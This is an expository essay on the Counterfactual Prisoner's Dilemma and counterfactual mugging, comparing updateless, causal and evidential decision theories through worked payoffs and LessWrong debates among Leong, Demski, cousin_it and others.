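# The Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma as an Argument for Updateless Choice

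## Why would anyone refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging?

The Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how agents should choose when the results are uncertain. Chris Leong published it on the forum LessWrong in December 2019, and another user, cousin_it, came up with it independently. Leong wanted a reason to pay in an older problem, counterfactual mugging, where paying looks like an excellent deal before a coin lands but a waste of money afterwards. Some people who have thought hard about counterfactual mugging would refuse to pay. The Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma is a reply to them, so this section starts with their case.

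### The bargain

In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Vladimir Nesov (2009) imagined a visit from Omega, a being that predicts people's choices perfectly and never lies. Omega tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks you for $100. On heads, it pays you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have handed over the $100 on tails. You learn about the arrangement only after the coin has landed tails, and you must then decide whether to pay.

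Call each way the coin could have landed, with everything that follows from it, a branch. Call a rule that fixes in advance what you do after each possible observation a policy. Omega asks for money in only one branch, so just two policies matter:

| Policy | If heads | If tails | Average before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

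Before the toss, paying is a good policy because its average payoff is 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950. After tails, only the middle column of payoffs still applies, and there paying costs $100 and never brings anything in return. Your preferences have not changed and Omega has not cheated, but learning that the coin landed tails has made paying the worse option.

Nesov's version of the problem rules out several easy reasons to pay. If you had known about the game beforehand, you could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 to a third party if you refused Omega, which would have made paying $100 the cheaper option, but you did not know. Nesov added in a postscript that the coin is deterministic and lands the same way in nearly all the parallel worlds of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, so you cannot justify paying by pointing to copies of yourself who got the money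 elsewhere. You will also never meet Omega again, whereas repeated visits would give even a committed refuser future winnings to protect. According to LessWrong's wiki entry on the problem, Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that most people say yes once they picture Omega as a regular part of the environment that often asks such questions.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) contains a card game equivalent to counterfactual mugging. Alice draws a card that is either high or low and may show it to Bob. Bob, who can predict how she plays, then states his honest probability that the card is high, and Alice loses the square of that probability in dollars. If she draws a low card, she is tempted to show it because her loss would then be zero. But if she is someone who shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a full dollar whenever she draws one. Her average loss is then 50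 cents. If she never shows a low card, Bob can only say one half, and she loses 25 cents whichever card she draws. To keep a high card secret, she has to accept a small loss when her card is low.

### Two ways of choosing, and four theories

Someone who refuses Omega chooses updatefully. She picks the best action given everything she now knows, including the result of the toss, and gives no weight to a branch she knows is unreal. Someone who pays chooses updatelessly, following the policy that looked best before the observation. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) illustrates this with an agent who has made no prior commitment, realises she would have liked to make one, and acts as if she had.

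This disagreement is separate from the older one between causal and evidential decision theory. A causal decision theorist chooses the action whose causal effects are best in expectation, while an evidential decision theorist chooses the action that would be the best news about the outcome. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) writes the causal rule as maximising E(U(a)) and the evidential rule as maximising E(U | A = a), where U is utility and A is the act. E(U(a)) is the average utility if an outside intervention set the act to a and left everything upstream of it unchanged. E(U | A = a) is the average utility among cases where the agent does a.

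The standard test case is Newcomb's problem. An open box holds $1,000, and a closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the closed one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the million in the closed box if she expected you to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. The evidential theorist takes only the closed box because doing so is strong evidence that it holds the million. People who take one box average $990,000, while people who take both average $11,000. The causal theorist takes both because the choice can't change what is in the closed box, and taking both yields $1,000 more whatever it holds.

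A prisoner's dilemma against a twin has the same structure. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), each twin gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. The twins sit in separate rooms and know that they reason identically. A causal theorist defects because her choice doesn't affect her twin's, and she gets $1,000. An evidential theorist cooperates and gets $1,000,000.

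Yudkowsky and Soares offer a third theory, functional decision theory. A functional decision theorist treats her choice as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would be best, given that the same output appears wherever anyone runs or predicts the function. She takes one box and cooperates with her twin. Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent follows the policy, or mapping from observations to actions, that has the highest expected utility as calculated before any observation. The two theories overlap heavily, and Yudkowsky and Soares mention in a footnote that their preferred version of functional decision theory also chooses among policies.

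Sjölander describes decades of debate without a consensus, and *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) contains a new defence of the causal answer in a prisoner's dilemma between two embezzlers. But counterfactual mugging divides decision theorists differently from Newcomb's problem. By LessWrong's account, evidential theorists join causal theorists in refusing to pay Omega. The evidential theorist willingly gives up $1,000 in Newcomb's problem, but here she already knows the coin landed tails, so paying would not be evidence of anything good. Only theories that still count the heads branch after the coin has landed recommend paying.

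### The refuser's objection

Leong set out the case for refusing in a LessWrong question titled *Counterfactual Mugging: Why should you pay?* (GreaterWrong, 2019). He posted it on 17 December 2019, four days before he published the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma. He leaned towards paying but was dissatisfied with every reason he had heard for it.

The refuser he describes understands the payoffs. She grants that her disposition to refuse would have cost her $10,000 if the coin had landed heads, but says this is irrelevant because she knows it didn't. Pointing out the $10,000 again does not answer her, because she is asking why a loss in a branch that isn't real should affect her choice.

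Leong went through several replies. You might pay because you care about your counterfactual self, the version of you who saw heads. Some people may, but it is easy to imagine an agent who doesn't, and this reply doesn't settle what that agent should do. You might also pay out of intellectual humility, since even a 1-in-50 chance that the refuser has the theory wrong would justify it (a fiftieth of $10,000 is $200). That is sensible advice for anyone who really meets Omega, but it doesn't help determine which theory is right. The slogan that rational agents should win, popular on LessWrong, doesn't help either. It supports taking one box in Newcomb's problem because people who do so end up rich, but in counterfactual mugging, refusing leaves you $100 better off in the only branch where you have a choice.

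The case for refusing could depend on metaphysics. In the discussion under *stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, one contributor observes that updatelessness about chance events fits well with modal realism, the view that other possible worlds exist just as ours does. On that view, the heads branch is real too. But few people will accept modal realism in order to justify paying $100, and a selfish refuser could accept it and still not care about her counterparts in other worlds.

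### "You would have precommitted"

Most people first reply that you would have promised to pay if anyone had asked you before the toss. According to LessWrong's wiki entry, people generally agree that someone who can commit in advance to paying should do so. Discussing a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to precommit to something, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had. They add that agents who do so tend to get rich.

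Leong replies that this gets the order wrong, because you did not precommit, and anyone who defends paying has to explain why you should act as if you had. I think the contrast he draws with Newcomb's problem is the best part of his reasoning.

If you take one box in Newcomb's problem, you discover that you were in effect committed to it all along. The predictor foresaw your choice, so acting as if you had precommitted earns you the million. In counterfactual mugging, once the coin has landed tails, you would prefer never to have committed to paying, and if you refuse, you discover that you never had. Demski calls cases like this, where the gain goes to a version of the agent in another branch, "mixed-upside".

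Someone might also refuse because it is unclear which earlier self should decide. A commenter under Nesov's post invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If you expect to meet No-mega with probability p and Omega with probability 1 − p, paying is worth 4,950 × (1 − p) and refusing is worth 10,000 × p, so paying is the better commitment only while p is below about 0.33. Other commenters reasonably replied that someone standing in front of Omega has plenty of evidence for Omega and none for No-mega. But this reply takes some observations into account while ignoring the result of the coin toss, so the payer needs to explain which observations should count. *Embedded Agency* gives a related caution that updateless decision theory makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation, and Nesov's agent had never heard of the game.

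Some philosophers accept the mismatch between planning and acting. Yudkowsky and Soares name two causal theorists, Burgess and Joyce, who hold that it can be rational to want to bind yourself now and rational to do the opposite later if you are unbound. Yudkowsky and Soares think a theory cannot be the right account of rational choice if it advises its followers to abandon it at the first opportunity. Others think sticking to the plan is worse than the mismatch. A critic writing in *On Functional Decision Theory* considers someone who has already been blackmailed and can escape ruin by paying $1. The critic calls it insane to refuse on the ground that refusers attract less blackmail.

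### Demski and Leong on what the average proves

Abram Demski, a decision theorist who writes on LessWrong, defended the precommitment argument at length in the replies to Leong's question. He thought Leong had missed its point. Demski sees decision theory as thinking that people do ahead of time to choose better later. When he considers counterfactual mugging in the abstract, he sees two equally likely branches, and he wants his future self to pay. He counts it against a way of reasoning if it would have him wish for one thing beforehand and do another in the moment.

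He compared the problem to planning a trip to the grocery store. You may drop the plan when you learn that the store is closed, but you should not plan to go even if it is closed and then turn back on learning that it is. The comparison makes the refuser look odd, but she can explain the difference. Your plan for a closed store affects only what happens if the store is closed, so the best plan is also the best thing to do when you find it closed. But in counterfactual mugging, Omega pays out on heads for what you would do on tails. The refuser can say that she planned to pay for the sake of the payout on heads, and that she lost this reason when she learned the coin had landed tails.

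Leong did not object to committing to pay in future muggings. He questioned whether to pay in a mugging already in front of you, which you had no chance to prepare for, and he raised the stakes: suppose Omega wants your hand, in return for having saved your life in the other branch. Demski answered that this could still be a good trade, since your life could just as easily have been at risk, and that paying does better on average. Leong then argued that this reasoning is circular. The payer uses the average to show that other branches should count in a decision, but the average already includes those branches, so it can persuade only someone who already agrees to count them.

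The charge succeeds against an argument that rests only on the $4,950 expected gain. It also applies outside this thread, to *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), where Soares and Fallenstein observe that agents who select policies outperform agents who condition on what they see whenever the two methods differ. That is true if one scores the agents before the observation, but a refuser who has seen tails will ask why anyone should score them from that earlier point.

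Demski denied that this was his argument. His premise was about what decision theory is for. People who discuss the problem are thinking ahead, whether or not they ever meet Omega, and its description includes both heads and tails. Without heads, it would be a different problem, in which a stranger demands $100 for no reason. He argued that the charge also applied to evidential decision theory. An evidential theorist who judges theories by how well they do once the situation has arrived will favour her own, because that is the standard she already uses, and any theory can be made to approve of itself in this way. If she instead asks how she would now like her future self to choose, she arrives at updatelessness.

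Leong called this an attempt at proof by definition. The problem requires only that heads was possible, and someone who refuses to pay can agree that it was possible but deny that it matters. However, he admitted that he had no argument from first principles for considering only the actual branch. He treated that as the default because most people start there. By then he had found his own argument for updateless choice and was not defending refusal. He and Demski disagreed about whether that argument was needed.

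Each of them is partly right. Demski shows that the refuser's standard is no more neutral than the payer's, and that she could not have endorsed it even a minute before the toss. This is a real drawback, and anyone who expects to meet predictors should take it seriously. But a person need not be persuaded by it if she has already seen tails, never made the plan, and is content to say that her earlier self would have wanted something else.

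To persuade someone who refuses without circularity, an argument would have to count only the money in the branch she knows to be real, so it could not average over branches or appeal to what she would have promised. It would have to show that she ends up with less money in that branch because she gives the other branch no weight, and that she cannot recover the loss through cleverer reasoning that still ignores the other branch. Counterfactual mugging cannot supply such an argument, because the only person in it who faces a choice has seen tails, and she ends up $100 better off by refusing. Leong's two-sided version, in which Omega makes the same request and the same conditional payment however the coin lands, is an attempt to supply one.

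## How does the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma work, and why does paying seem to win either way?

In a comment under Leong's question, cousin_it described a game in which the refuser seems to lose money in her own branch, and called it "a kind of symmetric counterfactual mugging". Leong replied that he had stumbled on the same idea that morning. Neither remembered seeing it before. cousin_it did not plan to write it up and suggested that Leong do so, with a link to the comment as an independent discovery. Leong published *The Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma* on 21 December 2019. Part of the post was later lost, apparently by accident, but Leong believes the most important parts survive.

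### The order of events

1. Omega tosses a coin where you can't see it.
2. Omega predicts what you would do if it told you that the coin had landed the other way.
3. Omega tells you how the coin really landed, explains the game and asks you for $100.
4. You pay or refuse.
5. Omega gives you $10,000 if it predicted that you would have paid on the other result.

Leong's 2019 wording left the timing of the prediction open. His restatement of the game, *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), adds that Omega predicts before you decide. The LessWrong wiki's version specifies that Omega predicts how you would respond to being told the other result. The hidden toss closes a loophole that a commenter found. If Omega imagined the other toss crudely, with the coin gaining spin without a cause, you could tell the imagined toss from the real one by watching closely. You could then pay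 only in the imagined one and keep the full $10,000.

If the coin lands heads, you get the $10,000 if and only if you would have paid $100 after tails. One reader of the 2026 post thought the game was the same as an offer of $10,000 for $100, but paying after heads has no effect on whether you get the prize.

Let h be 1 if you pay after heads and 0 if you refuse, and let t be the same for tails. Your payoff is 10,000t − 100h if the coin lands heads and 10,000h − 100t if it lands tails. There are four policies, because an updateless policy can still prescribe different responses to different observations, as Ihor Kendiukhov (2026) points out in *The Entangled Dimensions of Decision Theory*.

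| Policy | If heads | If tails | Average with a fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | +$9,900 | +$9,900 | +$9,900 |
| Pay only on heads | −$100 | +$10,000 | +$4,950 |
| Pay only on tails | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Leong's game amounts to two counterfactual muggings on one coin, one for each side, so the player is asked for money and may win a prize whichever way the coin lands. Someone who pays only on tails gets exactly what a payer gets in *Counterfactual Mugging*.

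### A prisoner's dilemma against yourself

In any prisoner's dilemma, including the game between twins, a player does best by defecting while the other cooperates. Mutual cooperation is next best, then mutual defection, and cooperating with a defector is worst. The example in *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* has payoffs of 5, 3, 2 and 0 in that order.

In Leong's game, paying is cooperating, and the other player is the version of you who saw the other side of the coin. You get $10,000 if only the other version pays, $9,900 if you both pay, and $0 if neither pays, and you lose $100 if only you pay. Refusing therefore leaves you $100 better off whatever the other version does. But if you both refuse for this reason, you each end up with $9,900 less than if you had both paid.

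Ordinary prisoners might try to bargain or threaten revenge, but you can't do either with someone who exists only if the coin landed differently. Leong also holds that the other player's choice isn't logically tied to yours, because that player has made a different observation, so one of you could pay while the other refused. His argument relies on this claim, though some critics think the two choices are linked.

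### Leong's argument

Laid out in steps, with the assumptions that he leaves partly implicit, the argument runs as follows.

1. After heads, an updateful agent counts only what can happen in the heads branch. She takes her response to tails as given, so paying just costs her $100, and she refuses.
2. After tails, she reasons in the same way and refuses again.
3. Omega predicts both refusals, so she gets nothing however the coin lands.
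4. Someone who always pays gets $9,900 however the coin lands.
5. The updateful agent therefore does worse in her own branch, which is the only one she cares about.
6. Her prize depends on how she would respond in the other branch, so judging her actions one at a time leaves out what decides most of her payoff. We should evaluate whole policies.
7. We should evaluate them from before the observation. Once you have let the coin settle your decision, it is too late for that decision to affect the prediction.
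8. Seen from before the toss, the two sides of the coin in counterfactual mugging are equally likely and paying averages $4,950. So you should pay there too, given a reasonable attitude to risk.

The first five steps undermine part of the refuser's case. In counterfactual mugging, she could dismiss the lost $10,000 because heads didn't happen. Here she loses it in the branch that did happen, whichever it was. She can still argue that refusing saves her $100 once Omega has made its prediction, as every defector in a prisoner's dilemma can, but she can no longer say that ignoring the other branch never costs her anything. Leong told Demski that he valued the example because it is a mathematical result that needs few assumptions, although people still have to interpret it.

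The last step is much weaker. Paying the mugger gains you nothing in your own branch, and Leong has conceded that paying in one game does not strictly commit you to paying in the other.

Someone could also challenge step 6 by continuing to judge single actions but making an exception for games shaped like a prisoner's dilemma. Leong calls this an "unprincipled fudge" but admits he has no solid argument against it. A commenter under *The Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma* suggested a different compromise, in which branches that didn't happen still count, but less than the real one.

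To test that compromise, suppose the agent gives the real branch a weight of 1 and the other branch a weight w between 0 and 1, and still treats her two choices as separate. With Omega's usual amounts, paying costs her $100 in the real branch and is worth $10,000 × w to her in the other. She therefore pays whenever w is above 0.01, so even a slight concern for the other branch is enough.

But Omega could charge more. If w is 0.5 and the price is $6,000, she refuses whichever way the coin lands, because $6,000 is more than half of $10,000. She gets nothing, while someone who always pays gets $4,000 either way. For any w below 1, a price between $10,000 × w and $10,000 has the same effect. Reducing the other branch's weight therefore only changes the prices at which the agent loses. This supports Leong's suspicion that there is no stable halfway position, at least of this kind.

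### What always paying guarantees

Always paying beats never paying by $9,900 in each branch. This is true whatever the odds, even with a coin that lands heads 99 times in 100. In counterfactual mugging, paying makes money on average only if the chance of heads is above 1 in 101, and even then a very cautious person might decline.

Kendiukhov separates the question of how to score a gamble from that of how choices at different times should fit together, and observes that debates on LessWrong mostly assume that gambles should be scored by expected utility. Leong's comparison between always paying and never paying is unusual because it doesn't need that assumption and requires only that you prefer more money to less.

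The guarantee that always paying leaves you richer than never paying depends on perfect prediction, since a fallible Omega might mistakenly reward someone who never pays. Suppose Omega is right with probability q, whatever your policy. Always paying then earns 10,000q − 100 on average, and never paying earns 10,000(1 − q). Always paying has the higher average when q is above 0.505, so Omega only needs to predict slightly better than chance. These averages are taken over Omega's possible mistakes within the real branch, so someone who refuses can't object that they count a branch she knows to be unreal.

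Always paying also doesn't beat every policy in every branch. If the coin lands heads, someone who pays only on tails collects $10,000, which is $100 more than someone who always pays. To rank always paying above that policy, you have to average over the branches again, and the result depends on the probability of heads. With a fair coin, always paying averages $9,900, compared with $4,950 for paying only on tails. If the coin lands heads more than about 99.01% of the time, paying only on tails has the higher average.

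Michele Campolo based an objection on this gap in the discussion under *Decision Theory is multifaceted*. Campolo's post describes two conflicting intuitions about counterfactual mugging. If you draw the problem as a tree, you can rank policies from the root, before the chance event, or you can start from your current position and ask why the rest of the tree matters. Campolo thought the same conflict arose in Leong's game. Before the toss, you want to pay on both sides. After heads, you want to refuse but still be someone who would have paid on tails, because that earns you $10,000.

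Leong replied that you get the $10,000 only if you would have paid on the opposite result. You could commit in advance to paying on tails alone, but then you get the money only half the time. If you wait for the coin and then refuse because of the result, you would have refused on the other side for the same reason, and you get nothing. Campolo then reworded the game so that Omega approaches you after the coin has landed heads, and asked whether "I refuse, and I would have paid on tails" was a false answer or an impossible one. Leong ended the exchange without answering, and suggested that each of them probably thought the other was confused.

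Someone could have a policy of paying only on tails, and if the coin lands heads, she will be richer than anyone who always pays. But she can't have reached that policy by the refuser's reasoning. Heads and tails differ only in name in this game, so "the coin has landed this way, and refusing saves me $100" is an equally good reason to refuse on either side. To refuse on only one side, she needs some further reason to treat them differently, and her policy will cost her $100 whenever the coin lands on the side where she pays.

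Campolo's objection shows that evaluating policies is not enough to make an agent updateless, a point Leong's argument passes over quickly. An agent who knows the coin landed heads can rank all four policies by their payoff on heads, and she will rank paying only on tails first. Likewise, if she had seen tails, she would have ranked paying only on heads first. She therefore refuses whichever side she sees and gets nothing, so Leong's argument needs step 7 as well as step 6.

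In discussing step 7, Campolo asks which observation the starting point should precede. It might be your first conscious moment, or the beginning of the universe, since everything you have ever observed could be the outcome of some earlier chance event. Leong answered that ideally you would follow something like updateless decision theory from the beginning of time. Since people aren't born knowing it, he would treat their earlier decisions as independent of the policy they later adopt. This sketch of an answer leaves open how much of what you already know you should set aside. In Leong's game, the starting point must clearly at least come before the news of the toss.

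### Could the refuser win on both sides?

cousin_it drew a further lesson from the game. An agent who ignores her other-branch selves can end up worse off for certain, and cousin_it could not think of any situation where the opposite happens. If there were one, each side could point to a game that embarrassed the other, and Leong's example would prove little.

Under fairly mild assumptions, no other policy, including whichever one an updateful agent ends up following, can do better than an updateless agent's policy in every branch. Suppose there are finitely many branches, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and let uᵢ(A) be the payoff of policy A in branch i. An updateless agent picks, beforehand, the policy A with the highest average payoff, p₁u₁(A) + … + pₙuₙ(A). If another policy B did better in every branch, uᵢ(B) would be greater than uᵢ(A) for each i. Multiplying each inequality by its probability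 and adding them up would then give B a higher average than A, which contradicts the choice of A.

The proof assumes that the agent could have chosen B, that she knows the payoffs and the possible branches, and that her policy doesn't alter the probabilities. It doesn't require her to maximise the average payoff. An agent who judged each policy by its worst branch would also prefer B to A, because if B has a higher payoff than A in every branch, its worst payoff is higher too.

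The most disputable assumption is that payoffs depend only on the policy and the branch. If Omega gave $10,000 to anyone who reasons updatefully, whatever they did, updateful agents would be certain to come out ahead. Most people would call that game unfair. Yudkowsky and Soares count a problem as fair when the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in it. Campolo finds this test unsatisfactory because it is unclear where a decision problem begins and ends, or what counts as behaviour when both policies and actions are involved. This objection matters less for Leong's game, because both agents choose from the same four policies and Omega pays by the same formula whatever their reasons.

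The proof shows that an updateless agent cannot lose in every branch, but she can still lose in some, as she does in counterfactual mugging when the coin lands tails. Someone who has seen tails can therefore accept the proof and still refuse to pay.

cousin_it tried to turn that case into a certain gain as well, by letting both agents bet on the coin at even odds beforehand. Suppose the refuser doesn't bet, and the payer stakes $5,050 on tails. On heads, the payer receives $10,000 from Omega and loses the bet, which leaves $4,950. On tails, the payer wins $5,050 and hands Omega $100, which again leaves $4,950. If the refuser does bet, the payer can adjust the stake and still finish $4,950 ahead on both sides. Leong doubted that this worked, because in counterfactual mugging nobody warns you about the game before the toss. With a warning, you could simply commit to paying.

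## Can an agent that updates pay too, and does the argument reach counterfactual mugging?

Leong's argument works only if the updateful agent refuses to pay whether the coin lands heads or tails. A commenter under his 2019 post replied that she could pay without giving up anything she believes. Suppose she has seen heads. She knows that Omega has predicted what she would do after tails, and she has good reason to think she would do the same in both cases. So if she pays, she can expect to receive the $10,000 in the branch she knows to be real. She is in the same position as someone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem, and she need not care about anyone in another branch.

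Leong had said that the two choices aren't linked because the two versions of you see different things. The commenter compared this to a prisoner's dilemma between twins, one in a green room and the other in a blue room. Nobody expects the colour of the walls to make one twin cooperate and the other defect, and whether the coin lands heads or tails is no more relevant to whether $100 is worth paying. Demski made a similar point in 2020, when Leong wrote about a variant of the game. He said that only a classical causal decision theorist has to end up with nothing, while an evidential one can get $9,900 in both cases if she believes her choices are correlated enough.

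### How strong the link must be

An updateful evidential agent who has seen heads compares two probabilities. Let a be the chance that she would have paid on tails, given that she pays now, and let b be the chance that she would have paid on tails, given that she refuses now. Paying is worth 10,000a − 100 and refusing is worth 10,000b, so she pays when

10,000 × (a − b) > 100.

Paying is better if a exceeds b by more than 1 percentage point. If a is 60% and b is 55%, paying is worth $5,900 and refusing $5,500. If Omega's predictions are right only 90% of the time, the gap must be more than 1.25 points.

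The philosopher David Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, found an equally low threshold in the older puzzles. He treated the other prisoner as a replica of you, whose choice can serve as a prediction of yours. Causal and evidential theorists disagree whenever the average of two confidence levels is above (1 + r)/2, where r is the small sum divided by the large one. The first is your confidence that the replica will match you if you accept the small sum, and the second is your confidence that it will match you if you decline. The threshold is 0.5005 for the usual amounts in Newcomb's problem and 0.505 for Leong's amounts, which is the 1-point condition in another form. Lewis thought that even a fellow prisoner who wasn't much like you might be reliable enough. A version of you who differs only in having seen the other side of a coin should easily be reliable enough.

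The link doesn't help an agent who already knows what she would do. If she is certain that she would refuse after tails, a and b are both zero, and paying after heads just costs her $100, so she refuses. For the same reason, she refuses after tails if she is certain that she would refuse after heads. To collect the $9,900, she has to see that her two choices are linked before she knows what either will be.

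### Leong's Principle F and the $200 repair

Leong found the objection hard to answer and tried to state the refuser's view more precisely. Under his Principle F, if you know a fact before you decide, that fact must be true in every option you consider. After heads, you may therefore compare paying and refusing only in situations where the coin landed heads. But Principle F doesn't specify what to assume about your response to tails. Leong wanted to treat it as independent of your response to heads, while the commenter wanted to vary the two together.

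Leong's reason was that you have to set aside some of what you know about yourself to deliberate at all. If you know you maximise utility, only one of your options is really possible, so you can't say it is better than the others. He proposed erasing the agent's knowledge of how she decides, so that she could imagine paying on one side and refusing on the other.

This erases more than deliberation requires. You can't already know which option you will take, but you can know that you would have taken the same one if the coin had landed the other way. Leong came to accept that an agent might well be in this position, and that paying then does bring her the $10,000. He also granted that Principle F leads to refusal only with the added assumption of independence.

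As a repair, he then suggested that Omega ask for $200 after tails and still $100 after heads. An agent that paid on heads and decided consistently would then no longer automatically pay on tails. He suspected that the agent would have to consider whole strategies instead.

The repair is too small to do that. After tails, she now needs a gap of 2 points instead of 1. A correlation can still be evidence without being automatic, and she knows that if she is willing to hand over $100 for a likely $10,000, she would very probably hand over $200. So she pays whichever way the coin lands and gets $9,900 after heads or $9,800 after tails, without comparing any policies.

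Leong's argument would work against some evidential agents if the two prices were further apart. Suppose Omega asks for $9,950 after tails and $100 after heads, and an agent who has seen tails thinks she is 98 percentage points more likely to get the prize if she pays than if she refuses. Paying raises her expected prize by $9,800 but costs $9,950, so she refuses. After heads, she can work out that she would have refused after tails, so paying would bring her no prize, and she refuses again. She gets nothing either way, while someone who always pays gets $9,900 after heads and $50 after tails. With a fair coin, always paying also has the highest average payoff. An agent who was certain that her choices matched would still pay, but with prices this far apart she would have little reason to be certain.

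### Can Leong have it both ways?

Leong wanted the commenter's agent to treat her choices as independent. This is in tension with his answer to Campolo, which relied on one rule governing both branches, so that anyone who acts updatefully after heads must also do so after tails.

Both claims can be true of a causal decision theorist. She takes her response to tails as given, because nothing she does now can affect it, but an onlooker who knows her rule can still foresee that she would refuse on both sides. Leong uses this link between her two responses to work out her winnings, so he can't require every updateful agent to ignore it. An updateful agent who takes it into account reasons as an evidential theorist does, and pays at the original prices. The agents who lose in the original game are therefore mainly those who are both updateful and causal theorists.

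Causal theorists have a decades-old reply. Omega has already made its prediction by the time it asks for money, so refusing leaves you $100 richer whatever it predicted. Nobody disputes these causal facts. A commenter under *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma* explained that the prediction and your choice agree because both depend on your decision process, and that your choice doesn't cause the prediction.

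Lewis gave the classic statement of this reply in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), whose title is the one-boxers' taunt to two-boxers. He answered that he and his fellow two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". In the same way, a causal theorist can say that people who always pay in Leong's game are richer because Omega offered them a better pair of options, from which they took the worse one. Wolfgang Schwarz, who criticized functional decision theory in *On Functional Decision Theory*, also thinks the result depends on how one compares the agents. If two agents face the same decision, the causal theorist does better. She does worse only if one also counts the worse options she is offered because of the kind of agent she is. Schwarz agrees that an engineer designing an agent for a whole lifetime should count them.

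Lewis did not expect to convert anyone, but he wondered whether one-boxers would at least have to agree that a predictor can reward irrationality. He concluded with regret that they wouldn't. Suppose a predictor announced a million for whichever choice evidential theory calls irrational. If people believed the announcement, making that choice would be strong evidence that they would get the million, so evidential theory would recommend it. The choice would then be both rational and irrational by evidential theory's own standard, so no predictor could carry out the plan. Evidential and causal theorists can therefore go on disagreeing about whether the evidential theorists' riches prove anything. Lewis called this a standoff, and *Richness and rationality* defends the same view of the taunt.

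Leong's game thus raises an objection that causal theorists already face in Newcomb's problem, and a theorist who accepts missing out on a million dollars there is unlikely to change her mind over $9,900.

### The step to counterfactual mugging

In counterfactual mugging, the evidential agent gains nothing from the link. Once she has seen tails, paying can only be evidence about what she would have received on heads, so it leaves her $100 poorer even if the gap is 100 points. The commenter concluded that one can consistently pay in Leong's game and refuse in Nesov's.

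Leong conceded the point, but he thought his game refuted the principle behind refusal, that we should consider only the branches consistent with what we know. He thought this removed the strongest objection to paying. The commenter answered that "considering" another branch could mean using your likely behaviour on tails as information about the prize waiting for you on heads, or it could mean acting for the benefit of the version of you who saw tails. People lose money in Leong's game by neglecting the information, and they can avoid that loss without acting for anyone else's benefit.

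Demski's distinction between mixed-upside and all-upside cases, from *Two Types of Updatelessness*, fits this difference. In an all-upside case, the agent who is deciding gets the gain herself. In a mixed-upside case, he writes, the claim that paying has the higher expected value depends entirely on the probabilities you started with. LessWrong's wiki entry on *Counterfactual Mugging* classes that problem as mixed-upside and contrasts it with Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker.

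The hitchhiker is stranded in the desert, and a driver who predicts perfectly will take her to town only if she will pay on arrival. Once in town, she can't refuse without contradicting the story, since the driver would have left a refuser behind. The commenter under Leong's post used this example to show that some facts you know depend on what you decide, which Principle F doesn't account for. In counterfactual mugging, a person can refuse after tails and keep her $100 without any such contradiction.

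Demski thought a decision theory could quite possibly handle the all-upside cases correctly without handling the mixed-upside cases correctly, and said that someone had already built one. He doubted that any natural theory would do the reverse. He also thought the two kinds of case might plausibly need separate mechanisms, with firm guarantees for all-upside cases and something weaker for the rest. If he is right, a stable decision theory could recommend paying in Leong's game without also recommending it in the mugging.

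Leong called an exception for prisoner's dilemmas an "unprincipled fudge". That is a fair criticism of someone who adds the exception just to escape his example, but the evidential agent adds no exception. In every problem, she compares how much money she should expect in her own branch given each action. If she is sure that her choices in the two branches match, she should expect $9,900 in Leong's game if she pays and nothing if she refuses. In the mugging, she should expect to lose $100 if she pays and nothing if she refuses.

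Suppose the prize after heads stays at $10,000 but the prize after tails is reduced to x. If x is $10,000, this is Leong's game, and if x is zero, someone who has seen tails is in the same position as in counterfactual mugging. An agent who updates, but is sure that her choices after heads and tails match, pays after tails only if x is above $100. Below $100, always paying loses money after tails, so it no longer beats never paying in both branches. An updateless agent would still pay after tails for the sake of the $10,000 after heads, even if x were zero. But she would need a different argument for paying, because it no longer guarantees a gain.

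### Could you be Omega's prediction?

An updateful agent may have a reason to pay in both games if she doubts what Omega tells her about the coin. Omega could predict her by running a simulation of her, telling it that the coin landed tails and seeing what it does. The simulated copy wouldn't know that it was a copy. So when she hears "tails", she can't be sure that she isn't the copy, or that the coin really landed tails.

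*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) develops this idea for causal decision theory (CDT). "Ex ante" means as judged beforehand. In Newcomb's problem, suppose you think you are equally likely to be the real chooser or the predictor's simulation. Taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million if you are the simulation, and costs you $1,000 if you are real. One-boxing is better on average by 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500, so a causal theorist can choose it without changing her theory.

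The same calculation works for Omega's two games. If the coin lands tails, only the real you hears "tails", and if it lands heads, only the copy does. The coin is fair, so when you hear "tails" you are equally likely to be either. Paying costs $100 if you are real and earns the real you $10,000 if you are the copy, so it is better by $4,950 on average in both games. An agent who pays for this reason is still updateful, because she gives no weight to branches she knows to be unreal. She just no longer knows that heads is one of them, since she might be the copy. This supports Leong's conclusion about the mugging without relying on his reason for it.

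A reader might object that Omega never lies, but the copy hears something false about the coin. For the argument to work, the copy must also care what happens to the real you, since it will never spend the $10,000 itself. One LessWrong contributor suggests that a rational agent would modify itself so that identical versions cared about each other. But Leong's refuser was selfish, and a selfish copy might prefer to keep its simulated $100. Cooper and colleagues avoid this problem by evaluating every copy's choices with a single utility function for the agent.

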